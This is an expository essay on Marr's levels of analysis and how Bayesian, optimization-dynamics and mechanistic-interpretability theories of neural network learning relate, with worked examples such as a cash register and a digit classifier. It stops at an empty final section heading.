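# Marr's Levels of Analysis and Theories of Neural Network Learning

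## Marr's three levels and three kinds of learning theory

Marr's levels of analysis are a scheme for explaining any system that processes information, such as a brain, a computer or a cash register. David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who spent his last years studying vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the scheme its standard form in *Vision*, a book published two years after his death. Marr (1982) held that a full understanding of such a system has three parts: what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. Many neuroscientists and psychologists still use these levels by default. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use them too, and some use them to argue that seemingly rival theories of learning are compatible.

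### The cash register

Marr uses the example of a cash register at a supermarket checkout. The computational level, the first and most abstract, covers what the register does and why. The register performs addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as (3, 4) to 7. Addition has the same properties in any system of numerals: the order and grouping of the numbers don't affect the sum, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that sums with it to zero.

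That leaves the question of why the register adds prices and does not, for instance, multiply them. Marr's answer comes from what shoppers expect of a bill:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total.
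4. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

These rules are the properties of addition, stated as facts about shopping. A register that multiplied prices, for example, would charge nothing for a whole basket if one item were free. Marr says it is a theorem that the four rules define addition, which makes addition the right computation for the job. The rules don't quite define it uniquely, because a register that rolled over to zero at $1,000 would also obey all four. Excluding that register would take a further rule, such as that adding a priced item must always raise the bill. The argument still has the form Marr wanted, in which facts about the task determine the function the machine should compute.

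The algorithmic level covers how the register adds, which includes the representation it uses for numbers and the procedure that works on it. Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. The Arabic numeral 37, the Roman XXXVII and the binary 100101 all describe the same number, but they make different information explicit. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. The representation also affects which procedures are practical. With Arabic digits, the register can add $2.75 and $1.48 column by column, as children do: 5 and 8 make 13, which gives 3 and a carried 1; 7, 4 and the carried 1 make 12, which gives 2 and a carried 1; and 2, 1 and the carried 1 make 4, for a total of $4.23. This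 procedure doesn't work with Roman numerals, because they have no columns to add. The register could also count up from 275 cents, one cent at a time, but that would take much longer to reach the same total.

The implementational level covers the physical parts. A mechanical register might hold its digits on toothed wheels and an electronic one in transistors, and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as either. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that played tic-tac-toe by a standard procedure for never losing. The scheme grew out of Marr's discussions with his collaborator Tomaso Poggio. Their early memo, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976), listed four levels, with particular mechanisms on a separate level between the algorithm and the hardware.

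### What, why, and how loosely the levels hang together

In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, the philosophers Shagrir and Bechtel argue that the computational level covers both what a system computes and why, and that most interpreters of Marr have kept the "what" and lost the "why". Their example is the retina. Marr proposed that it blurs the image and takes a second derivative, so that the points where the result crosses zero mark sudden changes in brightness. That formula is the "what". The "why" involves the world outside the eye, because whether those points can be called edges depends in particular on whether sudden changes in brightness tend to come from the boundaries of real objects. On this reading, a theory that names a function and gives no reason for it is incomplete at the computational level.

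The "why" question is also harder to answer than the "what" question, at least for minds. Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, observe that answers to "why" usually depend on a broader theory, such as evolution, and are more speculative than answers to "what". They recommend treating the two questions separately where possible.

Marr thought his colleagues neglected the computational level most. Trying to understand perception from neurons alone, he wrote, is like trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone. The structure of feathers and the different shapes of wings make sense only after we understand aerodynamics. Marr still insisted that a complete explanation needs all three levels.

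Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". There is a wide choice at each level, and some phenomena belong mainly to one. The afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb is a matter of physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation must be a network of neurons with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention the drawing's two good three-dimensional interpretations.

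Marr's levels are loosely coupled but not fully independent. In the last chapter of *Vision* (1982), an imaginary objector asks whether the levels are really independent, and Marr's reply begins "Not really". The computational theory depends almost entirely on the task, but the algorithm depends on both the task and the hardware. Nerve fibers can grow in three dimensions, so connections in a brain are easy to make and suit procedures that do many things at once, while the wiring of a conventional computer favors doing them one after another. The objector then asks what happens if neurons cannot easily carry out the best theory of a task and the brain uses a cruder version instead. Marr concedes that this has probably happened already, in the way people judge shape from shading, but he still defends work on the better theory as background for finding the version people do use. The concession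 is significant because it means that a correct analysis of the problem can be a wrong description of what the system computes.

Two theories at the same level, however, can conflict. Marr and Poggio published two procedures for matching the left eye's image with the right eye's in stereo vision, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human observers then persuaded them that the brain uses something close to the second procedure, not the first, but they did not change the computational theory.

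In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, the neuroscientist Pillow (2024) doubts that even the loose separation works for brains. He grants that it works for digital computers, where a textbook can state the problem of sorting a list and then compare several procedures for it. But he points out that in deep learning, a network's layout and training rule are often fundamental to what it can do. Máté Lengyel defends the framework in a companion article, *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*.

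### How a network learns

Marr wrote little about learning in his book. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, calls this omission surprising and proposes adding learning as a level above the computational one. The omission matters a good deal for neural networks, because training, rather than a programmer, produces the procedure a network follows.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. For example, a small image classifier that reads handwritten digits might take as input a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values. These feed into 100 hidden units, called hidden because they sit between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies every brightness value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each of ten output units then computes a score for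 one digit by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the hidden units' values, and the digit with the highest score becomes the label. The network has 79,510 weights, including the constants.

Four things determine how such a network turns out, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*: its architecture (the layout just described), the data, the task and the learning rule. The data here might be 5,000 pictures with their correct labels. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. The learning rule starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, it reads

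θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where ∇L, the gradient, records how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases.

For example, a network might have a single weight w, by which it multiplies its input, and one training example, in which an input of 2 should give 6. At w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so a step with η = 0.05 moves w to 1.8 and reduces the error to 5.76. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates all the weights together in this way, and reduces computation by estimating the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

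Low loss on the training pictures is a means to generalization, which is good performance on pictures that played no part in training. The classifier has about sixteen times as many weights as training pictures, and a great many settings of the weights would reproduce all 5,000 labels, including some that would be useless on a new picture. Yet networks like this often generalize well, and Simon and colleagues note that they do so better than classical theories of learning can guarantee or explain. A researcher can record every weight and every gradient, which correspond to the feathers in Marr's comparison with bird flight. Simon and colleagues therefore locate the obstacle in the complexity of the process, since none of it is hidden.

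Bayesian inference is the other piece of background. It is a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. A prior gives the probability of each hypothesis before the data come in, and a posterior gives its probability afterwards. For a hypothesis h and data D,

p(h | D) = p(D | h) p(h) / p(D).

In words, the more likely a hypothesis made the data, the more probability it gains. Suppose a coin is fair with prior probability 75% and two-headed with probability 25%, and three tosses all come up heads. A fair coin does that one time in eight, and a two-headed coin does it every time. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its chance of producing three heads, then rescaling so the results sum to one, gives a posterior of about 27% for the fair coin and 73% for the two-headed coin. The same method works with more hypotheses, including all the functions that a network can compute.

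### Three accounts of one classifier

The Bayesian-posterior account of learning starts from that last possibility. Before training, some functions are more probable than others, for instance because more settings of the weights produce them. The 5,000 labeled pictures then rule out, or make improbable, the functions that get the labels wrong. On this account, the classifier generalizes because most of the remaining probability lies on functions that also do well on new pictures. The question for the classifier is which functions are probable, given the prior and the data, and what label they give to a picture the network has not seen. The answer does not depend on the order in which the weights changed. Cooper and Peebles report that in cognitive science, theories of this form have come to dominate work at the computational level, where they describe what people infer but not how.

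The optimization-dynamics account explains what a network learns by the order of events in training. The weights change step by step, and where they end up depends on the starting point, the step size and the slopes along the way. Many endpoints would fit the training pictures equally well, but training tends to reach some of them and not others, a tendency that researchers call implicit bias. A theory of this kind has to explain what the classifier learns first from its initial weights, what it learns later, and why it arrives at this solution rather than another with the same loss. Simon and colleagues want a theory of roughly this kind, which they call learning mechanics. They compare the weights to a body moving through space, with gradients transmitting the forces, and they aim for numerical predictions about broad statistics of training more than about individual weights.

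The representation account begins with the trained network, while the other two begin with training. Researchers look inside the network for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for some property of the input, and for circuits, groups of connected units that compute with those features. They ask what information the hidden units carry and how the later weights turn it into a label. For example, one hidden unit might be active whenever the upper half of the picture contains a closed loop. That unit would represent the loop in Marr's sense, by making it explicit. The network might then compute the score for "8" from that unit and another for lower loops. This kind of research is known as mechanistic interpretability. Simon and colleagues call it the biology of deep learning, and they want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning.

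Suppose that the classifier labels a smudged 3 as an 8. One researcher explains that most of the functions that fit the training pictures, weighted by their prior probability, label this picture an 8. Another explains that the network learned to detect loops early in training, and that training stopped before it learned to discount smudges. A third finds the loop unit and shows that the smudge closes the gap in the 3 and switches the unit on. These explanations of the same mistake may answer three different questions, in which case all of them can be right, just as addition, carrying and wheels can all explain the total on a cash register. Or they may be competing answers to one question, like the two procedures for stereo vision, where the evidence for one was evidence against the other.

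## The argument that the theories need not conflict

Some researchers hold that the three explanations of the smudged 3 answer three different questions. Their reasoning, the compatibility argument, has three premises:

1. The Bayesian-posterior, optimization-dynamics and representation accounts describe one system at three different levels.
2. Answers at different levels do not contradict each other if what happens at each lower level at least roughly carries out what the level above describes. This requirement is the approximation condition.
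3. Neural networks meet the approximation condition.

If all three premises are true, the accounts need not conflict.

### Why the levels have to fit together

A faulty cash register shows why the argument needs the approximation condition. Suppose the register drops every carried digit, so it charges $3.13 for items priced at $2.75 and $1.48. "It adds the prices" answers a question about what the register computes, and "it sums each column and drops the carry" answers a question about how. But a machine that drops every carry does not add, so the two answers conflict even though they belong to different levels. If the register dropped a carry only once in a million sales, we could still say it adds.

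The same goes for the digit classifier. Suppose a Bayesian theory gives 80% of the posterior probability to functions that label the smudged 3 an 8. A researcher then trains 1,000 networks from different random starting weights. If about 800 of them label it an 8, training roughly carries out the inference the theory describes, at least for this picture. If only 100 do, either the theory has the wrong prior or training is doing something other than Bayesian inference.

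There has to be a limit on how roughly a model can approximate the ideal solution. *Bridging levels of analysis* (Kruschke, 2010), a letter about models of human cognition, explains why. A Bayesian explanation is attractive because it shows that people's behavior is the right response to a problem. If the model fits the behavior only after the modeler adds a poor approximation to Bayes' rule, the fit depends on the approximation, and the explanation no longer shows that the behavior is the right response. There are also many plausible approximations, and the ideal solution doesn't determine which one to use.

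### The case for Bayesian models and neural networks

Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton University, has developed the compatibility argument with several groups of co-authors. They mainly study human cognition, especially how people draw conclusions from limited evidence. Given a prior, Bayes' rule is the ideal solution to that problem, so they place Bayesian models at the computational level. They place neural networks at the algorithmic and implementational levels, as hypotheses about how minds and brains reach such conclusions. Their approximation condition is that the mind's process must come reasonably close to the ideal solution, and that neurons must carry out something like that process. They therefore need evidence that networks can approximate Bayesian inference.

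Part of the evidence is mathematical. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, show that the usual losses are likelihoods in another form. Suppose a network outputs y when the correct value is t, and we read y as the center of a bell curve with variance σ². The probability of t is then proportional to

exp(−(t − y)² / 2σ²).

A larger squared error means a lower probability, so the weights that minimize squared error also make the data most probable. Classifiers usually use a different loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is 0.36 if that probability is 70%, and 2.3 if it is 10%. Lowering either loss raises p(D | h), the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

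This result is exact, but it covers only half of Bayes' rule. If many settings of the weights fit all 5,000 training pictures equally well, they have the same likelihood, and only a prior can favor some of them over others. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant find a prior in weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. Suppose that before seeing any data we expect each weight to lie near zero, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of variance σ_w². The most probable weights after the data are then those that minimize

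Σ(t − y)² + λΣw², where λ = σ²/σ_w².

Gradient descent on this sum gives the update

w ← w(1 − 2ηλ) − η ∂L/∂w,

which is ordinary training plus weight decay. Take the network with a single weight from earlier, in which an input of 2 should give 6, and set λ to 1. A step from w = 1 with η = 0.05 first shrinks the weight to 0.9 and then adds 0.8, so it arrives at 1.7 and not 1.8. With more steps, the weight settles at 2.4, a compromise between the 3 that fits the data and the 0 that the prior favors.

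Stopping training early has a similar effect. If the same weight starts at zero and is trained without weight decay, the first three steps move it to 1.2, 1.92 and 2.35. Stopping there gives almost the same weight as training to the end with weight decay. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant report that, in special cases, stopping after t steps is equivalent to full training with a penalty on large weights whose strength is proportional to 1/t. This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior whose variance grows with the length of training.

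These results support premise 3 less than they may seem to. Weight decay finds a single setting of the weights, at a peak of the posterior, while the posterior spreads probability over many settings. In the one-weight example with both variances equal to 1, the posterior is a bell curve centered on 2.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.45. For an input of 10, weight decay predicts 24, and the full posterior predicts 24 give or take 4.5. The peak in this example is in the middle of the distribution, but in a network with 79,510 weights, the highest peak may be so narrow that most of the probability lies elsewhere, on functions that label the smudged 3 differently.

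Another limitation of the early-stopping result is that its prior depends on when the researcher stops training, although a prior is supposed to be fixed before the data come in. The theorist derives the prior from the training procedure, so the agreement between the two restates one description in the terms of the other and doesn't test either. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant also acknowledge that their analysis of these biases rests on simplifying assumptions, because even networks with one hidden layer are hard to analyze.

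In one case, a network carries out Bayesian inference exactly. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and the word "winner" appears in 80% of spam and 20% of other mail. By Bayes' rule, an email with the word has an 80% chance of being spam, and an email without it has a 20% chance. A network with no hidden units gives the same answers if its weight for the word is 2.77, its constant is −1.39, and it converts its total s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The match holds for any number of words, provided they appear independently of each other within spam and within other mail. However, this inference is about whether a new email is spam, not about which weights to learn.

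Other networks learn to approximate posteriors from examples. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant describe one with just two hidden units that did better on problems like those it was trained on than on unfamiliar ones. People similarly reason better about probabilities when the numbers are believable. So a network may meet the approximation condition on common problems but not on rare ones.

### Giving a network a prior

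Bayesian models of language use much richer priors than a preference for small weights. They often define the prior over grammars or other symbolic rules, and standard networks have no such prior built in. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tested whether a network could acquire one anyway.

They began with an existing Bayesian model that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" gives the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model's prior favors languages with short definitions. McCoy and Griffiths drew many languages from this prior and generated strings from each. They then used meta-learning, in which a system practices on many tasks in order to get better at learning new ones:

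1. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings from one language.
2. Measure the copy's errors on other strings from the same language.
3. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better.
4. Repeat with another language.

The result is a set of starting weights from which ordinary training learns this kind of language quickly. Under certain conditions, a few steps of gradient descent act like a Gaussian prior centered on the starting weights, so adjusting the starting weights amounts to learning the center of that prior.

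McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages held out of the meta-learning, with between 1 and 10,000 training strings for each. It learned almost as much from a given amount of data as the Bayesian model did. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples to match the Bayesian model. The network with the distilled prior took at most 2.5 minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days. It could also learn from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, which was too much data for the Bayesian model to handle.

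The experiment shows that a network can behave much like a Bayesian learner with a symbolic prior, but not that networks usually do. The standard network had the same architecture and learned each language by the same procedure, but without the special starting weights it fell far short of the Bayesian model. Premise 3 was therefore roughly true of one network and false of the other, relative to the same Bayesian theory. Distillation also worked less well in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, than in the older kind that McCoy and Griffiths used. They present meta-learning only as a tool for building a model with a chosen prior, and they don't claim that people acquire their own biases this way.

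### From human minds to network training

Cognitive scientists use both Bayesian models and neural networks to model the human mind, whereas theories of deep learning try to explain the network itself. This makes parts of the argument easier to test. A psychologist has to argue that the brain learns by something like gradient descent, but a network's learning rule is in its code. A psychologist can also choose a prior that makes a model fit people's answers, whereas a network's architecture and random starting weights make some functions more probable than others before training begins. Researchers can also retrain the network thousands of times and compare the results with a Bayesian posterior.

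Other parts become harder because the argument about deep learning involves three accounts, whereas Griffiths and his co-authors relate two kinds of model. The argument works only if training approximates the posterior and a trained network's circuits stand in the right relation to training. The second condition is not obviously met, because the circuits that recognize a digit do not carry out gradient descent.

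Premise 1, that the accounts sit at three different levels, also needs support, because a theory's mathematical form does not determine its level. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that Bayes' rule can describe either the best answer to a problem or a procedure someone follows to reach an answer. Researchers also disagree about where the accounts belong. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) places probabilistic models mainly at the computational level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places mechanistic interpretability at the implementational level, but Griffiths, Lake and colleagues treat a network's internal representations as part of the algorithmic level.

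Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) had already applied the compatibility argument to network training in *Probabilistic models of cognition*. They wrote that, at the computational level, a network with hidden layers searches a huge space of functions for one that fits its training data. The error corresponds to the likelihood, and the prior either gives all weights equal probability or gives small weights higher probability. Gradient descent finds at least a local maximum of the posterior without listing the hypotheses or applying Bayes' rule.

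This description is correct, but it leaves out what theories of generalization most need to explain. If the prior treats all weights alike, every setting that fits the 5,000 labels perfectly is tied for the maximum, including those that fail on new data. The Bayesian-posterior and optimization-dynamics accounts both try to explain which of these settings training reaches, so they may make predictions about the same outcome.

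### The dispute of 2010

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues made their case in one of two opposing articles in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The other, *Letting structure emerge* (McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, 2010), favored connectionism, which explains thought by networks of simple units whose connections change with experience. The two groups disagreed about structures such as grammars and family trees of species. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues wanted to include these structures in the computational-level theory, as hypotheses that a learner chooses among. *Letting structure emerge* treated them as at best approximate descriptions of what a network does, and compared them to the passages of an anthill, which ants produce without a blueprint by moving grains of dirt when certain gases build up.

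Griffiths, Chater and colleagues drew on experiments about how people generalize. In one, participants learned that a few animals, such as horses, cows and dolphins, had some property and judged whether all mammals had it. A Bayesian model that arranged the animals in a tree predicted the answers better than one that arranged them in a two-dimensional space. When the question was about artifacts found near various American cities, the two-dimensional model did better. Different kinds of things seemed to need different structures, and a Bayesian model could infer from the data which one to use.

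McClelland and colleagues replied that real subjects do not fit such structures well. For example, predatory birds, fish and mammals share properties that cut across the branches of a family tree. They described a network that learned facts such as "a canary can fly". Nobody gave it a tree, but it learned to separate plants from animals and later to separate kinds of animals. For a while, it called a goat a dog, because dogs were more common in its training data. They argued that this sequence resembles children's development, and that abstract theories had mostly not addressed such changes.

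Distinguishing the levels removes part of this disagreement. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues denied that a Bayesian theory requires people to store hypotheses or calculate with Bayes' rule, so evidence that the brain does neither would not refute such a theory. But McClelland and his co-authors rejected the idea that the two approaches were "simply different levels of description". They doubted that the goal of learning a language is to find its grammar, or that the goal of learning about animals is to find the right structure. They thought the learner gradually adjusts its connections until it has suitable expectations in each context. This is a rival account of what problem the learner solves, so the two sides disagree partly at the computational level.

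The two sides also expected different behavior. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues suggested that a child who hears that dolphins are mammals might drastically change her inferences about them. McClelland and colleagues thought that people can memorize such a fact immediately but take years to reorganize their concepts. An experiment could therefore favor one side even if the theories belong to different levels.

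McClelland and colleagues also thought that treating the levels as independent was counterproductive, partly because supporters of a Bayesian theory could blame any failed prediction on a lower level. One of their examples shows how a mechanism can change a theory of function. Certain networks overwrite old knowledge when they have to learn conflicting new facts quickly. This weakness led McClelland and two earlier co-authors to propose that the brain has two memory systems, a fast one in the hippocampus and a slow one in the neocortex. Researchers who ignored the mechanism would have had no reason to propose two systems.

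Griffiths has since moved somewhat closer to the connectionists' position. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues concede that modern networks undermine the traditional evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level, because networks now combine ideas and learn rules in ways that once seemed to require symbols. They keep symbols at the computational level, in part because these networks learned from language, computer code and other data that symbolic systems produced. *It Is What It Isn’t* repeats the older objection that Bayesian approaches generally select from structures specified in advance and do not let structure emerge. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) combines the two approaches, on the grounds that Bayesian models make it easy to test different assumptions and networks handle complex data better.

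### Independent, linked or identical

People who say the theories are compatible may mean that the theories are independent, that they are compatible only if the right link holds between them, or that they are one theory in several forms. The imaginary experiment with 1,000 classifiers shows how these claims differ. Suppose the posterior predicts that 80% of the networks will label the smudged 3 an 8, and only 10% do. If the theories were independent, this result would not count against the Bayesian theory. If they were compatible only when linked, the Bayesian theory would be wrong about these networks, at least with this prior. If they were one theory in several forms, the mismatch could only result from a mathematical error.

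The premises do not show that the theories are independent, because under the approximation condition, findings about training can count against a theory of the posterior. Not many researchers who call the approaches complementary mean that they are independent, either. Simon and colleagues, for example, see learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability as studies of the same system at different levels of abstraction, but they expect learning mechanics to challenge some of interpretability's assumptions.

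The premises don't establish that there is only one theory. *Modeling language and cognition with deep unsupervised learning* comes close to this claim by proposing that deep networks which learn to generate data could unify connectionism and structured Bayesian models. Huber and Cowell (2010), in *Theory-driven modeling or model-driven theorizing?*, give a worked example from research on memory. Huber's theory is that people discount what they have just seen so as not to confuse it with what they see next. He and his colleagues first expressed it as a Bayesian model and then as a neural network whose connections weaken with use. A later probabilistic model behaved like the weakening connections and contained the original Bayesian model as a special case. The spam network and the one-weight network with weight decay allow similar translations, but each translation has to be proved separately.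 Two different theories can also make roughly the same predictions.

The premises support the conclusion that the accounts are compatible if they are linked. Compatibility therefore depends on facts about the particular network, and it may hold for one architecture, training method or dataset but not another.

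## Which system the levels describe, and what kind of level they are

The first premise of the compatibility argument is that the three accounts describe one system at three levels. But training a classifier involves two systems. The learner takes in 5,000 labeled pictures and a set of random starting weights, and returns a network. The trained network takes in one picture and returns a digit. If D is the training data, θ₀ the starting weights and x a new picture, the learner computes

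(D, θ₀) → θ

and the trained network computes

x → f_θ(x),

where f_θ is the function that the network computes with weights θ. (The first formula leaves out the random choice of batches.)

In the same way, a factory that makes cash registers differs from the registers themselves. The factory turns steel into registers, while a register adds prices into a total. Marr's three questions make sense for both, but the factory's methods, such as stamping steel, are not the methods a register uses to add prices.

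### Three levels for each system

The learner and the trained network each have their own problem, procedure and physical parts. For the digit classifier, they might be as follows:

| | Learner | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational level | Find a function that will label new pictures correctly, given 5,000 examples (Bayesian-posterior account) | Name the digit that the writer meant |
| Algorithmic level | Start from random weights and take small steps that reduce the loss (optimization-dynamics account) | Detect strokes and loops, and combine them into ten scores (representation account) |
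| Implementational level | The chips that calculate the gradients and store the weights | The chip, perhaps in a phone, that multiplies and adds |

The 79,510 weights belong in both columns. They are the learner's output, as $4.23 is the cash register's, and they are also part of the procedure that the trained network uses to produce its own output.

Two of the three accounts mostly concern the learner, and the representation account mostly concerns the trained network. The division isn't strict, because a posterior over functions also implies a prediction about how a network will label the smudged 3, and a theory of training dynamics may cover how the loop unit forms. Still, premise 1 is false as it stands, because the accounts do not describe three levels of one system.

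The approximation condition therefore applies only within a column: gradient descent might roughly carry out Bayesian inference, and loop detection might roughly carry out digit recognition. Across columns, what the first describes produces what the second describes, so the loop unit is a product of training and does not carry it out. Accounts in different columns can still conflict. Suppose a theory of dynamics predicts that networks learn strokes before loops. If researchers examine networks halfway through training and find loop units but no stroke units, the theory is wrong. They may also find differences that a posterior over functions cannot capture, such as two networks that give every picture the same label by different procedures.

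None of the three accounts fills the top-right cell, which Marr would have wanted filled first. A theory in that cell would explain what makes some patterns of pixels a handwritten 3 and others an 8. Simon and colleagues discuss a similar gap when they reply to critics who want a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning. They think the field needs both and list a theory of natural data among their open problems.

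### Where researchers have put the parts

Published uses of Marr's levels often combine the two columns, which is one reason their assignments differ. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, recommend the levels as a common framework for debates about machine learning. One of their examples is the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games from screen images. They place its goal, choosing actions that maximize reward, at the computational level.

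Hamrick and Mohamed place Q-learning, a procedure for estimating how much reward will follow each action, at the algorithmic level. Suppose the system rates moving the paddle left at 5 points, makes the move, scores 1 point, and now rates its best next move at 6. This suggests the move was worth 1 + 6 = 7 points, so training raises its rating from 5 toward 7. (The actual method gives later rewards somewhat less weight.) A different procedure, SARSA, uses the rating of the move the system actually makes next, which may not be the best one. They place the network's architecture, the optimizer that updates its weights, and settings such as the step size at the implementational level.

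Hamrick and Mohamed then analyze one component of the system, a convolutional network, by itself. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can respond to an object in the same way wherever the object appears. They put the network's architecture at the algorithmic level, one level higher than in their analysis of the whole system, because other architectures could process images too. The choice of processors is at the implementational level. They say that other classifications are possible and that they welcome disagreement because it exposes hidden assumptions.

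*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the training objective at the computational level. A language model's objective is mainly to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The paper argues that this objective explains some odd mistakes. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. It also decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

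The explanation is plausible, but it crosses from one column to the other. The learner rewarded predicting text, while the person typing the question wanted the trained network to count. Anyone who described the network's problem as counting would have the wrong function. Marr conceded that a similar mistake could happen with the perception of shape from shading.

Ku and colleagues distinguish the other two levels largely by research method. They put representations at the algorithmic level when researchers infer them from a model's answers. For instance, researchers asked language models to rate the similarity of pairs of musical tones. The ratings fell as the tones moved apart but rose again at an octave, which suggests that the models represent pitch as a spiral, as people do. Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons, circuits and patterns of activity at the implementational level, so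 the same spiral would belong there if researchers found it in the activity of the neurons instead. This is a reasonable way to organize a toolkit, but it doesn't establish which level an account of representations belongs to.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, separate the learning process from the trained network. They observe that earlier work, including Hamrick and Mohamed's, applies Marr's levels to the learning process. This is useful for judging design decisions, but they call it "orthogonal" to the question of what the trained network represents and which procedure it follows. Applying the levels to a trained network without interpreting it gives only a trivial description, in which its representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is the sequence of multiplications and additions that turns inputs into outputs. The same description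 would be equally true of a network with random weights, so it cannot explain why the digit classifier recognizes digits. Davies and Khakzar therefore divide the work on trained networks into semantic interpretation, which means working out which properties of the input a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which means working out what operations it performs on those representations.

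The difference matters, for example, when critics say that the deep Q-network does not really know what a ball or a paddle is. Hamrick and Mohamed divide this complaint into two criticisms. At the computational level, the goal rewards points rather than knowledge of objects. At the implementational level, a convolutional network may be a poor way to represent separate objects. Both criticisms concern the design, so neither settles whether training gave this particular network something that tracks the ball. Researchers could find that out only by examining the network.

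Architecture is hard to assign to a level because it affects both the learner and the trained network, and it affects the learner in more than one way. It determines which functions the learner can return and how many settings of the weights produce each one, so a Bayesian theory treats it as part of the prior. It also affects the slope of the loss at every step of training. In the trained network, architecture restricts the procedure, so all the information the digit classifier uses about a picture has to pass through 100 hidden units. We therefore have to say which system we mean before asking which level architecture belongs to.

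### Learning as a level of its own

Poggio wants to add learning as a level above the computational one, and evolution as a level above learning. He argues that people who know how a system learns to recognize objects can build a machine that recognizes them, even if they don't understand the procedure the machine ends up using. Similarly, people who knew how to evolve learners would not have to understand any particular learning procedure.

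Poggio printed objections from two colleagues at the end of his report. Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr on shape recognition, pointed out that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms. He drew them in a column beside those of a vision module, essentially as in the table above. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was anything more than a particular learning algorithm. He also doubted that anyone could completely describe a complex system at the "learning" level, as Marr's levels require, without radically changing what "level" means. Poggio allowed that other arrangements might be more logical than his, but he wanted the list to reflect what scientists now accept as understanding.

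Nishihara's version is better for the compatibility argument. If learning were a single level above computation, the posterior and dynamics accounts would both belong to that level, and Marr's scheme would not distinguish them. With two columns, the two accounts can belong to different levels of the learner.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that, for now, we understand a network best through its objective, learning rule and architecture, which all belong to the learner's column. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and students can understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them, but Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody they know feels able to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

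Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference in terms of compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Engineers who tried to shrink networks that classify photographs could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable values, and even networks that recognize handwritten digits are hard to translate into a form people find readable. They think this is because the world is full of facts that do not follow from anything simpler. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network with as much knowledge has to store such facts.

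They also point out that the weights of a trained network are of little use beyond the task it already does, whereas engineers can use the training recipe to build new systems. But the recipe is short only if it leaves out the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether a description of vision must include a whole dataset of photographs, and suggests that there may be shorter descriptions of what all well-performing networks have in common.

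Lillicrap and Kording's argument is a good reason to study the learner, but it does not make the representation account unnecessary. Someone who knows the objective, the learning rule and the architecture still doesn't know why the classifier took the smudged 3 for an 8. Retraining the network with the same data and random choices would reproduce the mistake without explaining it. Lillicrap and Kording allow for a useful language between the code and the weights, but their test for such a language is demanding. It should let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it.

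### Parts, grain and context

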